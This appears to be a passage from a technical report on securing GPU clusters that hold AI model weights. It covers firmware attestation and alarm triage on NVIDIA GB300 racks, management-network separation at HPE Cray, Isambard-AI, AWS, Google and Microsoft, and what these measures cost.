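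- NVIDIA asked customers to bring every component in a rack to version 1.0.6, because a mixture could upset the recovery of failed NVLink connections. The smallest safe stage after the spares is therefore a whole rack.

NVIDIA's update procedure for GB200 switch trays starts with a dry run, followed by updates to the BMC and FPGA, the CPLDs, the boot firmware and finally the operating system. After an update, staff should check settings as well as hashes, because a BMC update on the GB300 reset the leak-detection settings to their defaults, including whether a leak shuts down the tray.

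### Swapping a faulty part

A replacement part brings in firmware that the operator hasn't checked. Lenovo's installation guide for the GB300 rack reminds technicians that adapters and other spare parts can contain firmware.

The repair ticket should identify both the part being removed and its replacement. The verifier deletes the old identity, accepts the new one only in the tray under repair and only while the ticket is open, and keeps the tray out of service until every device in it has passed verification. If a new identity appears without a ticket, someone has to inspect the rack in person.

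The cluster's own records may lag behind hardware changes. In GB300 release 1.0.6, GPUs from a removed tray could remain in the system's list with the address 0.0.0.0. NVIDIA's notes include this problem under both fixed and known issues. Staff should compare the system's list with the verifier's after each swap.

### Three alarms a day

Suppose each of the 288 compute trays in a 1,152-GPU cluster has ten attesting devices: four GPUs, four ConnectX-8 cards, a BlueField-3 card and a BMC. Suppose also that 0.1% of devices fail their daily check for harmless reasons.

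288 × 10 × 0.001 = 2.88 alarms per day

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the number of alarms changes in proportion to it. Counting the boot firmware, the FPGA and the host management controller would raise the number. At the same rate, NVIDIA's largest cloud layout, with 18,432 trays, would have about 184 alarms a day.

The smaller cluster would have about 1,050 harmless alarms a year. If someone tampered with one device in that time, staff would have to pick out that alarm from the harmless ones.

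Components can fail their checks for harmless reasons. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers reported this as a mismatch. A fault in early GB300 firmware could make a GPU's own check fail if measurements were requested during startup. Another fault occasionally produced a badly encoded certificate.

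NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes a GB200 problem in which the reference value for one GPU measurement came from the device's certificate, while the GPU reported a value that included extra hardware state. A simple comparison of the two values would presumably have failed on every GPU at once, even healthy ones. It is therefore wise to run a new verifier for a few weeks before letting it block anything.

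Repeating a failed check after ten minutes reduces the number of alarms a person has to examine. If two-thirds of the failures are temporary, about one alarm a day remains.

If the failures are independent, eight or more will occur on the same day only three or four times a year. When that many do occur, they probably have a common cause, such as a bad update, and staff should look for it before they examine the devices one by one.

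### A missed update or tampering?

Most alarms fit one of a few patterns:

| What the verifier sees | Most likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, or an unreadable certificate | A fault, or a device that is still starting | Retry, then repair |
| The hash of an earlier genuine release | A missed update | Check the update log |
| Two stored copies of the firmware that differ, both genuine | An interrupted update | Run the update again |
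| A current BMC with an outdated FPGA | An update that left out the FPGA | Install the full package |
| The same unknown hash on every device of one model | A missing reference file | Ask the maker |
| An unknown hash on one device | Tampering, or an unusual hardware repair | Isolate the tray |
| A genuine report from the wrong device | An unrecorded swap, or a forwarded report | Isolate the tray and inspect it |

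In NVIDIA's switch trays, each component with an external root of trust keeps two copies of its firmware, and the root of trust measures both. NVIDIA assumes in its reference values that the copies are identical, which is true except during an update. It tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value, such as serial numbers. A verifier that treated those as failures would raise an alarm for every device.

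A device may be running an old release because somebody missed it during an update, or because an attacker installed that release to bring back a flaw. The update log usually shows which. If the log shows that the update succeeded and the device has since gone back to the old release, staff should treat this as tampering unless a colleague can explain it.

When every device of one model reports the same unknown hash, the correct value still has to come from the manufacturer. Adding the reported hash to the list of good values would clear the alarms, but it could also approve tampered devices, since a supplier's employee who had altered an entire batch would produce exactly this pattern.

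### When to take a machine out of a training run

If the cluster saves its progress once an hour, stopping a run for every alarm would lose an average of half an hour of work each time, or 576 GPU-hours. At 2.88 alarms a day, that is 6% of the cluster's capacity, not counting the time it takes to restart.

Ignoring a real intrusion could cost the company its model, though, so the response should depend on the pattern:

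- **At once:** an unknown hash on one device, a report from the wrong device, or an unexplained return to an older release.
- **At the next saved copy:** a missed update that leaves a serious known flaw open, or a device that still doesn't answer after several attempts.
- **At the next maintenance:** any other missed or incomplete update.

To take a tray out of service immediately, the operator stops giving it keys, blocks its production and management ports, and restarts the run on a spare. The tray should stay powered on until staff have saved the attestation report, the logs and, if possible, a copy of the firmware, because a restart could erase traces of the intruder. Staff should also check the other trays that the same administrators or update server had reached.

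A university that publishes its models could let most training runs reach the next checkpoint first, since waiting that hour puts little at risk.

### Cleaning a server between customers

Eclypsium's test on a rented IBM server, published in February 2019 as Cloudborne, is still the best-known case of a failed clean-up. The researchers added an account to the server's BMC, changed a single bit of its firmware and returned the machine. When they rented it again, IBM's clean-up had removed the account but not the firmware change.

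IBM responded by reinstalling factory firmware on every BMC between customers, even if it was already up to date. It also began erasing the BMCs' logs and changing their passwords. Always reinstalling the firmware is a sound rule, but an implant like iLOBleed could fake the reinstallation, so the operator has to restart the BMC and attest it afterwards.

GB300 racks need this step as much as older servers do. NVIDIA's release 1.0.1 had no way to switch off the IPMI channel from the host to its BMC. NVIDIA advised operators to limit who has administrator rights on the host, but a company that rents out whole servers can't do that. NVIDIA promised a fix in later firmware, and a rental company should confirm that it has the fix before accepting its first customer.

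A full changeover could go like this:

1. Disconnect the tray from the production network.
2. Erase the drives and memory, and reset the TPM and boot firmware, as NVIDIA's rule SEC21 requires.
3. Reinstall the firmware of the BMC and of every other part that the customer could have written to.
4. Delete the BMC's accounts, set a new password and restore the standard settings.
5. Cut all power to the tray, including the standby power that keeps the BMC running, and restore it.
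6. Attest every device, and release the tray only if all of them pass.

Step 3 can be slow. On the DGX B300, updates to the boot firmware, four CPLDs and the GPU tray take about 95 minutes if they run one after another. This delay matters much more when customers stay for an afternoon than when they stay for a month. Virtual machines are better for short rentals because customers never have administrator rights on the host.

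SEC21 also applies when the operator replaces hardware. A tray that comes back from repair should go through the same steps as one that comes back from a customer.

### Disposal

Before a server leaves the building, the operator should delete its identities from the verifier's list. Otherwise a later owner could recover an attestation key with one of the 2025 memory-bus attacks and use it to ask for the weights.

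The BMC also needs a full wipe, because it may hold passwords, certificates and addresses from the management network. S.O.L.I.D. requires products to have a way to erase all user data, private keys and factory secrets without physically destroying the device. A buyer should have the vendor demonstrate this erasure on a sample, since nobody can add the feature when the rack is retired.

Broken parts are harder to wipe, because a drive or network card that no longer starts can't erase its own data. Warranty terms often require the customer to return them. A company with secret weights should negotiate the right to keep and destroy broken parts, and record the serial number of each one it destroys.

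## How supercomputing centres and cloud companies do it

The University of Bristol protects the management side of its AI supercomputer mainly by controlling who can get onto the management network. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also limit access, but they design their own security chips too and check each server's firmware before allowing it to do any work. A company that buys chips by the million can have the boards changed, while a university buys finished machines and has to work with what the maker supplies.

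### HPE Cray EX: separate networks, shared switches

Several national research centres run HPE's Cray EX supercomputers. The management software, Cray System Management (CSM), runs on its own group of servers. HPE's *CSM Overview* describes two internal networks. The hardware management network connects the BMCs, the power distribution units and the switches for keyboards and screens. The node management network connects the management servers to every compute node, which is HPE's term for a server that runs users' jobs.

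The one exception is the first management server's BMC, which connects to the site's own network, presumably so that staff can start that server when nothing else is running. The site has to protect this BMC with its own access rules, because an intruder who took over the first management server could probably reach the rest of the machine.

At installation, HPE gives each network its own range of addresses and exposes none of them to the outside. The ranges prevent two devices from getting the same address, but only rules in the switches and routers can stop a compute node from sending packets to a BMC.

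In HPE's description of its Cray line, each compute node has a 1-gigabit-per-second link to a management switch in the rack, physically separate from the fast network that carries data between jobs. BMCs also connect to the management switches, where VLANs separate the traffic logically. Users' code therefore runs on machines cabled to the same set of switches as the BMCs.

HPE deliberately moved away from stricter physical separation. *User and Administrative Access for CSM-Based Systems*, by HPE engineers Lovell-Troy and Lynn, explains that centres used to treat a supercomputer as an appliance, safe inside a protected network. That assumption failed when customers began connecting these machines to the rest of their data centres. HPE's replacement has four layers: access lists on the switches, firewalls on the servers, individual logins, and rules about what each person may do. The root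 password of a management server is not enough to control the whole machine, because commands go through an interface that checks the person's permissions.

This is close to the zero-trust approach. Like any gateway, it checks only the commands that pass through it, so the access lists matter most, because they have to stop packets sent directly to a BMC.

Installing version 1.4 of HPE's system software did not set up detailed access lists for customers' connections, so each site had to add its own. HPE planned to include these lists in version 1.5, along with an optional VLAN for administrators. At sites that use this VLAN, the system accepts administrators' logins and commands only from there (HPE, 2021). A centre with an older installation should check whether anyone added the lists.

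In version 1.4, compute nodes reached outside services through the management switches, and Lovell-Troy and Lynn warn that those switches could become a bottleneck on large systems. Version 1.5 can send this traffic over the fast network instead, which also takes users' traffic off the switches that serve the BMCs.

There is less to report about roots of trust. HPE (2023) lists "node attestation" among CSM's security features, along with a certificate that identifies each node. Such a certificate shows which node is making a request but not whether the node's BMC runs genuine firmware, so a buyer has to ask HPE about that.

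CSM can also run with a full air gap, using its own name and time servers. Lovell-Troy and Lynn note that without an outside clock, the system's time can drift so far that certificates stop working. They recommend connecting to the site's time, name and login servers where possible. Using the site's login server conflicts with the NSA's advice to keep a separate one for management.

### Isambard-AI in Bristol

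Isambard-AI is a Cray EX machine at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 NVIDIA chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU. It serves the government's AI Safety Institute and university researchers across the UK. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how the university controls access to the machine, based on its first 168 chips.

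The design follows NIST's zones for supercomputers and adds another zone for security monitoring. Users enter through public cloud services, which the university separates physically and logically from the machine. The security zone is in a different cloud account. The management zone is only logically separated from the others, although Alam and colleagues describe administrators' access as "completely isolated". Neither the other zones nor the public internet can reach the management zone directly.

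An administrator gets in like this:

1. The administrator signs in to an account used only for administration, with a hardware security key. At least one colleague confirmed the person's identity before the account existed.
2. A login service in the public cloud issues a token for one role, valid for a limited time.
3. The token admits the administrator to a private network built with Tailscale, a commercial VPN product.
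4. From there, the administrator logs in to a bastion that serves only the management side.
5. The cluster checks its own access list before it allows a privileged operation.

No account has full rights everywhere. Someone who stole a token could use one role until the token expired.

The university also has a "kill switch" that lets someone outside the Isambard team quickly disconnect a single user or shut down the users' bastion altogether. The administrators' private network has a similar switch. This suits a site with a small staff, because stopping an intruder doesn't require waking an engineer. However, using the administrators' switch also cuts off the usual access of the people who would repair the damage.

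Every login depends on the public cloud, so a broken internet link could lock administrators out of a working supercomputer. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in 2021, so a site that copies this design needs an emergency account that works from inside the building.

Logs leave the machine by a route that the administrators do not fully control. The university's central IT department runs the programs that forward selected logs, and the security company NCC Group monitors those logs around the clock. An administrator who wanted to hide something would have to get past two other organisations.

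The team finished the work in under six months. In September 2024, 45 people at a workshop logged in and ran notebooks on the machine at the same time without trouble. Alam and colleagues also report several shortcomings:

- The zones can be confusing, and adding users and services will make them harder to manage.
- Supercomputing centres have little experience with Tailscale, so connecting it to their usual administration tools may take extra work.
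- Encryption is not yet common on supercomputers' fast networks and shared file systems, partly for performance reasons.

The first of these is a security problem as well as a nuisance, because confused staff make exceptions.

Alam and colleagues cover how people prove their identity but not how servers prove what firmware they run. This gap matters at Isambard-AI because, for speed, it runs jobs directly on the hardware without virtual machines. An intruder who gained administrator rights on a compute node would be one step from its BMC.

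### How a research centre differs from an AI company

Isambard-AI has to admit researchers whom the University of Bristol has never met. They log in with accounts from their own institutions, through an international system that links more than 8,000 login and service providers. Bristol relies on those institutions to check who their members are, and researchers who leave an institution automatically lose the ability to log in through it. An AI company can restrict its training cluster to its own employees, which reduces the risk from stolen outside accounts but makes malicious insiders a greater concern.

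The university excludes these outside accounts from management. Its administrators, about 20 people from the same institution, use a separate login provider. This part of the design would work equally well at a company.

The two also have different things to protect. Isambard-AI handles only the "Official" tier of the UK government's three security classifications, and much of its research is open, so logical separation is defensible there.

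Research centres usually keep a machine for years, because a grant pays for it once. The maker may stop issuing security fixes for the machine's BMCs while it is still in use. Bristol had little equipment left from its previous machine, Isambard 2, which Alam and colleagues found a great advantage. A centre that runs three generations side by side would need more exceptions and more people to track them.

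A staff of 20 can't easily provide two approvers for a firmware update at three in the morning. The university paid for outside monitoring and put its login services in a public cloud. An AI company protecting secret weights has more reason to run both itself, since every outside service adds a supplier that somebody could break into.

### AWS Nitro: a server that nobody logs in to

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, keeps management functions off the part of the server that customers use. In its Nitro System, launched in 2017, separate cards in each server handle networking, storage and control. Each card is a small computer with its own firmware.

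AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the main card, the Nitro Controller, as the only gateway between the server and the networks that control it. If the server has a BMC, it connects to the Nitro cards through a private network inside the case. The BMC apparently has no connection to a management switch, so an intruder on one BMC could not attack neighbouring BMCs directly, as they could on an ordinary management network.

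The Nitro Controller is also the server's root of trust. When the server starts:

1. The controller checks its own firmware, starting from code in read-only memory. If anything has changed, it can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and the server goes out of service.
2. A second part, the Nitro Security Chip on the main circuit board, holds the CPUs and the BMC in reset.
3. The controller verifies the boot firmware, the BMC's firmware and all other firmware in the system.
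4. The security chip then lets the CPUs and the BMC start.

While the server runs, the security chip prevents the CPUs from changing firmware, even if a customer has rented the whole machine. This would have stopped the firmware change that Eclypsium's researchers made to a rented IBM server. The chip also sits on the fast connection between the BMC and the CPU, where AWS can block traffic to restrict attacks in either direction.

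AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. Staff do maintenance with a limited set of commands, and AWS logs each one. The small program that divides a server into virtual machines has no command line and no networking code. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro components only answer commands during normal operation and never open a connection to another system. Any attempt to open one is therefore suspicious, which makes an implant harder to hide.

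The code that receives commands is still exposed to the network. AWS has proved mathematically that the part of this code that reads control messages contains no memory-safety errors, a common type of flaw that lets attackers run their own code. This is a sensible part to verify, because Moore's team found that an attacker could exploit HPE's iLO 4 before logging in.

Nitro also concentrates trust, as a cluster manager does, because the controller in every server takes its orders from AWS's central services.

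On 1 December 2026, AWS introduced its Nitro v7 card together with servers built around NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the card handles up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous version. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model could leave a server in 5 seconds. All of a server's outside traffic passes through these cards, so they would be a good place to limit how fast weights can leave.

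### Google's Titan chips

Google puts a security chip called Titan in its servers, network equipment and other devices. It designed the first version in 2014. Titan is a guard chip that can check the firmware of a CPU, a BMC or an AI accelerator.

Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes in unusual detail how the chips get their identities. Machines do this in a locked room with no people in it. Each chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses without revealing it to the equipment beside it. The chip outputs only a public key, which Google stores in a database, so the factory has no list of secrets for a thief to copy. When a server later joins Google's network, Google looks up its chip in that database.

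Google also uses encrypted credentials to enforce the result of a measured boot. Each server needs a private key and certificate to communicate with other servers, and Titan decrypts them only if the server has started approved software. A server with the wrong firmware or operating system kernel cannot use its credentials, so other machines will not exchange traffic with it and it receives no jobs.

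This makes it easier to retire firmware with known flaws. When Google fixes a serious flaw in a kernel, it issues every server a new certificate tied to the corrected version and cancels the old one. Servers that missed the update drop out until they install it.

The same method works for Titan's own firmware. A chip running version 7, for example, can derive the keys for versions 1 to 7 but not for version 8. If version 7 has a flaw, Google releases version 8 and encrypts the new certificates with the version 8 key. A chip that stays on version 7, or that an attacker rolls back to it, can't decrypt them.

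At Google, a server that fails goes to automated repair. Google may have no alternative at its size, but an AI company that copies this method should save the server's measurements before the repair, in case tampering caused the failure.

Google is stricter than most about its BMCs. Once a machine is on, its BMC accepts network traffic only over TLS, the encryption that websites use, or ALTS, Google's own equivalent. That rules out plain IPMI. On machines that another company designed, Google passes the management traffic through its own processor so that it doesn't have to rely on the other company's login or encryption. An AI company could do much the same by putting a relay in front of its BMCs, without designing any chips.

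Google also requires more than one person for administrative actions, so a single stolen account can't do serious damage. It removes debugging connectors from its boards and makes their serial consoles read-only. On its latest boards, one working Titan chip is enough to restore all the firmware in the machine.

Google's current architecture, Titanium, adds Caliptra to Titan because someone with access to the circuit board could interfere with the connection between Titan and the processor. Google described this in September 2024, before the first Caliptra chips were due on the market, so some of it may have been planned rather than in use. By January 2025, Google had reported that newer Titan installations used built-in roots of trust.

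### Microsoft's Cerberus and Hydra

Microsoft contributed the design of its root of trust, Cerberus, to the Open Compute Project in 2017. According to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, each chip has its own identity, with a certificate that leads back to Microsoft. Cerberus measures the host, the BMC and peripherals such as network cards, which is more than a TPM alone would normally check.

Cerberus was a separate part that guarded other components. Microsoft then worked with the chipmaker Nuvoton to develop Hydra, a BMC chip with security built in, which it introduced in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. Microsoft developed it because attackers can misuse the privileged connections to the CPU that BMCs use to collect debugging data.

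Hydra has a built-in root of trust and hardware protection on each of its management connections. It is part of a removable control module that Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* (2025) lists among the current building blocks of its cloud, Azure. Another building block is Azure Boost, a controller that runs Azure's management software apart from the CPU that customers use, much like a Nitro card. Azure Boost also blocks servers from connecting to Azure unless they have an approved security configuration.

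Microsoft also records firmware in a ledger whose entries nobody can change. If a supplier gave Microsoft one version of its firmware to review and shipped another, the shipped version would have no matching entry. Auditors can use the ledger to verify where firmware came from and that it is the version on record. They can't use it to verify that the firmware is free of flaws, so Microsoft's claim that every component is "verifiably secure" goes too far.

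A newer part, the Azure Integrated HSM, holds encryption keys inside the server and never releases them to the software that uses them. Microsoft has published the module's firmware and lets customers check by attestation that the approved version is running. This is stronger evidence than a description, but it covers only one chip and doesn't show who can reach the BMC next to it.

### What outsiders have examined

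The best-documented review is of AWS. At the end of 2022, AWS hired NCC Group to examine the design of Nitro, and Redford (2023) published the result in *Public Report* on 3 May 2023. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* (Liguori) lists the seven claims that NCC Group confirmed, including that AWS employees have no way to log in to a host, that administrative commands always require permission and leave a log entry, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

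NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design". This is useful, but a sound design can still have faulty code, as Supermicro's three rounds of fixes showed. None of the seven claims covers how AWS separates its control network from other networks. AWS paid for the review, which is normal, and the review predates Nitro v7 by more than three years.

AWS's newest evidence is about 330,000 lines of computer-checked models and proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors. Chong, Dockins and colleagues prove that one customer's virtual machine can't read or change another's private data through the operations the proofs cover. These include creating and running a virtual machine, but not yet managing PCI devices, which include most GPUs. The proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly.

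Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. This would let them check whether the proved statements match what AWS tells its customers, which a proof checker can't do. The proofs concern virtual machines, so a developer that rents whole servers would still depend on the Nitro cards and the security chip.

Google cites an outside review, but it covers only how one of Google's storage products protects disk encryption keys, not BMCs or boot firmware. Anyone can study OpenTitan, the open-source project that Google uses in its Titan chips, but a public design does not prove that a particular chip matches it.

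Microsoft used to review its hardware internally, and in 2023 it helped found the S.A.F.E. scheme so that approved outside companies could review it.

In October 2024, Bristol was still planning an independent assessment against the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework, followed by certification under the ISO 27001 standard.

### What a developer can learn before renting

An AI developer that rents servers from a cloud company can't inspect the management network. It relies on the company's statements, any outside reviews, and attestation reports from the chips it uses. Its contract may also restrict staff access, as AWS's service terms do (AWS, 2026). Such terms don't stop an intruder, but they give the customer a claim if the company breaks them.

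The most useful question is whether all the BMCs in a rack of NVIDIA servers sit behind the cloud company's security hardware. If some connect directly to a management switch, descriptions of Nitro, Titan or Hydra don't show how well those BMCs are protected.

The SL5 Standard is at best an indirect guide to the developers' own sites, because it sets out what a site should have. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but readers can't infer from it how either company connects its BMCs today.

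### Logical, physical or air-gapped

None of the five arrangements has an air gap around management in normal use. Bristol's administrators work over a VPN. A cloud company could hardly use an air gap, because a customer's request to start or stop a server arrives over the internet and becomes a command to that server. AWS and Microsoft instead physically separate the computer inside each server that receives the command. AWS calls its control network "dedicated", which could mean separate cables or a separate logical network on shared ones.

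| System | Separation of management traffic | Root of trust | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE Cray EX, standard design | Physical from the fast network, logical between BMCs and compute nodes | Node attestation, hardware basis unclear | Possible, but not usual |
| Isambard-AI | Logical for management, physical for the users' entrance and security monitoring | Unclear | No |
| AWS | Physical inside the server, unclear on the network | Nitro Controller, extended by the Nitro Security Chip | No |
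| Google | Unclear on the network, with encrypted protocols at the BMC | Titan, with Caliptra in the current architecture | No |
| Microsoft Azure | Physical inside the server, unclear on the network | Cerberus, then Hydra's built-in root of trust, with Caliptra in the current design | No |

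## What the measures cost

For the 1,152-GPU cluster in 16 racks, a physically separate management network would cost about $160,000 to $600,000. Logical separation on shared switches would cost $130,000 to $460,000. Both are less than 1% of the price of the racks. That price already includes most of the hardware for roots of trust, which then take engineers' time, make the operator dependent on the manufacturers and sometimes delay a purchase.

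### The price of the racks

Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts a GB300 rack at just under $5.0 million, based on recent purchase orders. Installing it in an existing building brings the total to $5.68 million. The orders were small, so large buyers probably pay less. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives a higher figure of $6 million to $6.5 million.

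The shares below use $5.0 million per rack, or $80 million for 16 racks. These figures exclude production switches, storage and the building. At $6.5 million per rack, every share would be about a quarter lower.

### The network budget

Each rack comes with two SN2201 management switches, so the rack price already covers the largest group of management switches. For an SN2201 bought separately, AVENDOR's *NVIDIA Spectrum SN2201 Ethernet Switch* lists a sale price of $3,719 and a regular price of $4,551, Tekmentum's *Spectrum SN2201 Ethernet Switch* lists $3,896, and SHI's *NVIDIA Spectrum SN2201 Series* lists €3,952. At AVENDOR's prices, 32 switches would cost $119,000 to $146,000. The versions inside the racks run on direct current and may be priced differently.

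The table uses a shop price for the 48-port switches. Its other prices are assumptions, which a buyer should replace with quotes from suppliers.

| Item | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches for ports outside the racks | Six with 48 ports, in place of three with 96 | $22,000 | $27,000 |
| Copper cables | 1,500 at $6 to $14 | $9,000 | $21,000 |
| Uplinks, with optics and fibre | 38 at $500, or 76 at $2,000 | $19,000 | $152,000 |
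| Firewalls | Two at $10,000 to $40,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Bastions, relay, update and log servers | Six at $5,000 to $15,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Design, cabling and testing | 240 to 720 hours at $125 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Total for logical separation | | $130,000 | $460,000 |
| Aggregation switches | Two at $15,000, or four at $35,000 | $30,000 | $140,000 |
| Total for physical separation | | $160,000 | $600,000 |

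Logical separation costs 0.16% to 0.58% of the price of the racks, and physical separation costs 0.20% to 0.75%. The aggregation switches account for the entire difference. The number of uplinks per switch (one or two) and the price of the optics affect the total about as much as the choice between logical and physical separation.

The firewalls and servers cost nearly the same for one rack as for 16. They would add 1% to 3.4% to the price of a single $5 million rack, so a small site should combine several of the servers' jobs on one or two machines.

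Buyers should check what a supplier's quote leaves out. The parts list in Cisco's enterprise design has one 48-port management switch outside the racks, whatever the size of the cluster. That switch has enough ports for the 12 storage servers in the basic configuration, which need 24, but not for the maximum of 32 servers, which need 64. Cisco also leaves the production switches' management ports to be connected separately, and a cluster of this size has about 100 of them.

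NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 71 copper management cables per rack, compared with the 81 ports counted earlier, apparently because it includes one cable per NVLink switch tray and none for the cooling unit. Over 16 racks the difference is 160 cables, which hardly affects the cost because it adds at most $2,240.

### What a root of trust adds to the price

NVIDIA specifies a TPM and secure boot support in every GB300 compute tray, and the BMC on each BlueField-3 card has an external root of trust. Buyers cannot get a discount by ordering the rack without these features, so they never see a separate price for them.

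As an upper estimate, if the root-of-trust circuit added $50 to the price of each of the roughly 300 attesting parts in a rack, the total would be $15,000 per rack, or 0.3%. The real figure is probably lower, because many of these parts have the circuit built into a chip they need anyway. Caliptra's design is open source, so chip makers pay no licence fee for it, but they still pay for engineering and testing.

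The time added to each start also costs little. If checking firmware adds two minutes, a restart of the whole cluster loses 38 GPU-hours. Data Gravity calculates $2.88 per GPU-hour for a rack in use 80% of the time, which puts the loss at about $110.

The verifier needs little computing power. With ten attesting devices per tray, a daily check of the cluster produces 2,880 reports, or two per minute. Three small servers, at the price assumed for the bastions, would cost $15,000 to $45,000, and the third would serve only as a backup.

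Engineering is the largest cost. Somebody has to connect the verifier to the job scheduler, collect the reference values, match each identity to a tray and find out which mismatches are harmless. If this takes one engineer three to twelve months, at $250,000 a year including overheads, it costs $63,000 to $250,000. Most of this work is the same for 16 racks as for 1,000 racks of the same model, so the cost per rack is far higher for a small operator.

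### Waiting for a compliant part

A delayed purchase can cost more than all of this. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, uses a financial model to estimate that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the site's lifetime. At the same rate per megawatt, the 16 racks, which draw up to 2.3 megawatts, would lose about $950,000 per month of delay. A delay of about 19 days would cost as much as the most expensive version of the separate network.

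The loss is higher if the racks have arrived and stand idle. Data Gravity's figures for depreciation and rented space come to about $64,000 a day for 16 racks.

An operator should therefore accept a delay only for parts that can read the model weights and that no other measure can contain. It should ask about such parts before signing the contract, when switching suppliers may not delay anything. A power supply can instead go on the restricted VLAN with a written exception, which takes a few hours of work.

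### Depending on the maker's keys

The holder of the signing key decides which firmware a chip will run. The holder is usually the maker, so an owner cannot fix a flaw in the firmware after the maker stops issuing fixes, even with the source code and the necessary skill. Caliptra offers a second signature that lets the owner block new firmware, but not install firmware that the maker has not signed.

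The end of firmware fixes could become the largest cost. Data Gravity spreads the cost of a rack over five years, while NVIDIA maintains its long-term firmware for ConnectX-8 cards for up to three. A company that replaced a rack after three years because fixes had ended would write off about $2.3 million of its $5.68 million cost, less the rack's resale value. Most companies would keep the rack and restrict its connections instead. Even so, buyers have more reason to negotiate the support period than the price of any chip.

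### AMD processors locked to one server maker

AMD's Platform Secure Boot shows how a root of trust can also restrict repair and resale. In a statement to ServeTheHome in 2020, AMD explained how it works:

1. The processor leaves AMD's factory unlocked and works in any maker's compatible board.
2. A server maker that wants the protection enables the feature on its boards.
3. When the processor first starts in such a board, one-time fuses inside it bind it to the key with which the server maker signs its boot firmware.
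4. From then on, the processor works only in boards that use the same key.

AMD's Platform Secure Boot (PSB) stops a processor from running altered boot firmware, but it can also lock the processor to one vendor's servers. ServeTheHome discovered this during a 2018 review, when a processor that had been in a Dell server no longer worked in the site's other test systems. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* later confirmed the same practice at Lenovo.

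For repairs, the lock mostly means that operators must keep the right spares. A processor from a failed Dell board still works in another Dell board with the same key, but an operator with servers from three makers can no longer keep one stock of processors for all of them. The operator should also ask each maker what happens to the locked processors if the signing key is stolen.

Locking processors hurts resale more. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* describes how recycling companies often take old servers apart and sell the processors separately. A locked processor has fewer possible buyers and looks the same as an unlocked one, so an honest seller needs a record of which server it came from. Dell acknowledged the trade-off and said it "wanted to err on the side of security", since few customers take servers apart this way.

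HPE provides much the same protection without the lock. It first told ServeTheHome that it used AMD's feature, then corrected this to say that it puts the root of trust in its own BMC chip and does not alter the processor's fuses. Server vendors can therefore choose whether to use the lock, and a buyer who cares about resale can ask for a server without it.

For a large AI cluster, the loss of resale value is minor. AMD's lock does not affect a GB300 compute tray, which has NVIDIA's own processors on the same module as the GPUs. It could affect the management and storage servers. If 60 of those each lost $1,000 in value, the owner would lose $60,000, less than 0.1% of the price of the racks. The lock is a bigger concern for a university laboratory that buys used processors.

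### Staff and other running costs

After the first year, most of the money goes on people. These are assumptions for the 16-rack cluster, again at $125 an hour:

- Maintaining the verifier and its reference values takes a quarter to half of one engineer's time, or $63,000 to $125,000 a year.
- Examining one alarm a day, at an hour each, costs $46,000.
- Five firmware releases a year, with 48 hours each for checking, carrying in and approving the files, cost $30,000.
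- Isolation tests and recovery drills take 200 hours, or $25,000.
- Support contracts cost 10% to 20% of the network equipment's price each year, or $13,000 to $102,000.

Together, the two measures cost about $180,000 to $330,000 a year. By Data Gravity's figures, owning and housing the 16 racks costs $23.3 million a year, so the measures add 0.8% to 1.4%. Within four years, the operator will have spent more on running the measures than on buying the separate network.

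The staff time adds up to less than one full-time job, but one person cannot approve their own firmware updates or be on call every night. A company with several clusters already has enough engineers to share this work, but a university with two administrators would have to hire someone or do without the stricter rules.

### What slower repairs cost

Suppose the cluster has 30 repairs a month, which fits the failure rates given earlier, and isolation adds 30 minutes to each because an engineer has to wait for approval and go through the bastion. If each fault takes one compute tray out of service, the loss is:

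30 repairs × 0.5 hours × 4 GPUs = 60 GPU-hours a month

The value of a GPU-hour depends on who is valuing it. Data Gravity's $2.88 is a cost, which is the appropriate measure for a company that trains its own models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a large US data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run, which works out at about $1.90 per GPU-hour for a rack drawing 142 kilowatts. Epoch AI assumes older GB200 racks and an owner with a gigawatt of capacity.

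A company that rents out its GPUs loses the rental price instead. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median of $5.45 per hour for the newest group of GPUs in November 2026, although that group includes a cheaper gaming card. IntuitionLabs found prices of about $6.88 to $14.24 at the three largest cloud companies in September.

| What stands idle during the delay | GPU-hours a month | At $2.88 | At $5.45 | At $14.24 |
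|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compute tray | 60 | $170 | $330 | $850 |
| One rack | 1,080 | $3,100 | $5,900 | $15,400 |
| The whole cluster | 17,280 | $50,000 | $94,000 | $246,000 |

The amount of GPU time lost therefore depends almost entirely on whether the other GPUs have to wait. If a training run needs every tray, each half-hour delay stops 1,152 GPUs, and the operator loses 2% of the month's GPU-hours. Keeping one tray as a spare uses 2,880 GPU-hours a month, a sixth of that loss, and lets the run restart while the repair continues. Most operators would want a spare anyway, because even automated repairs can take hours.

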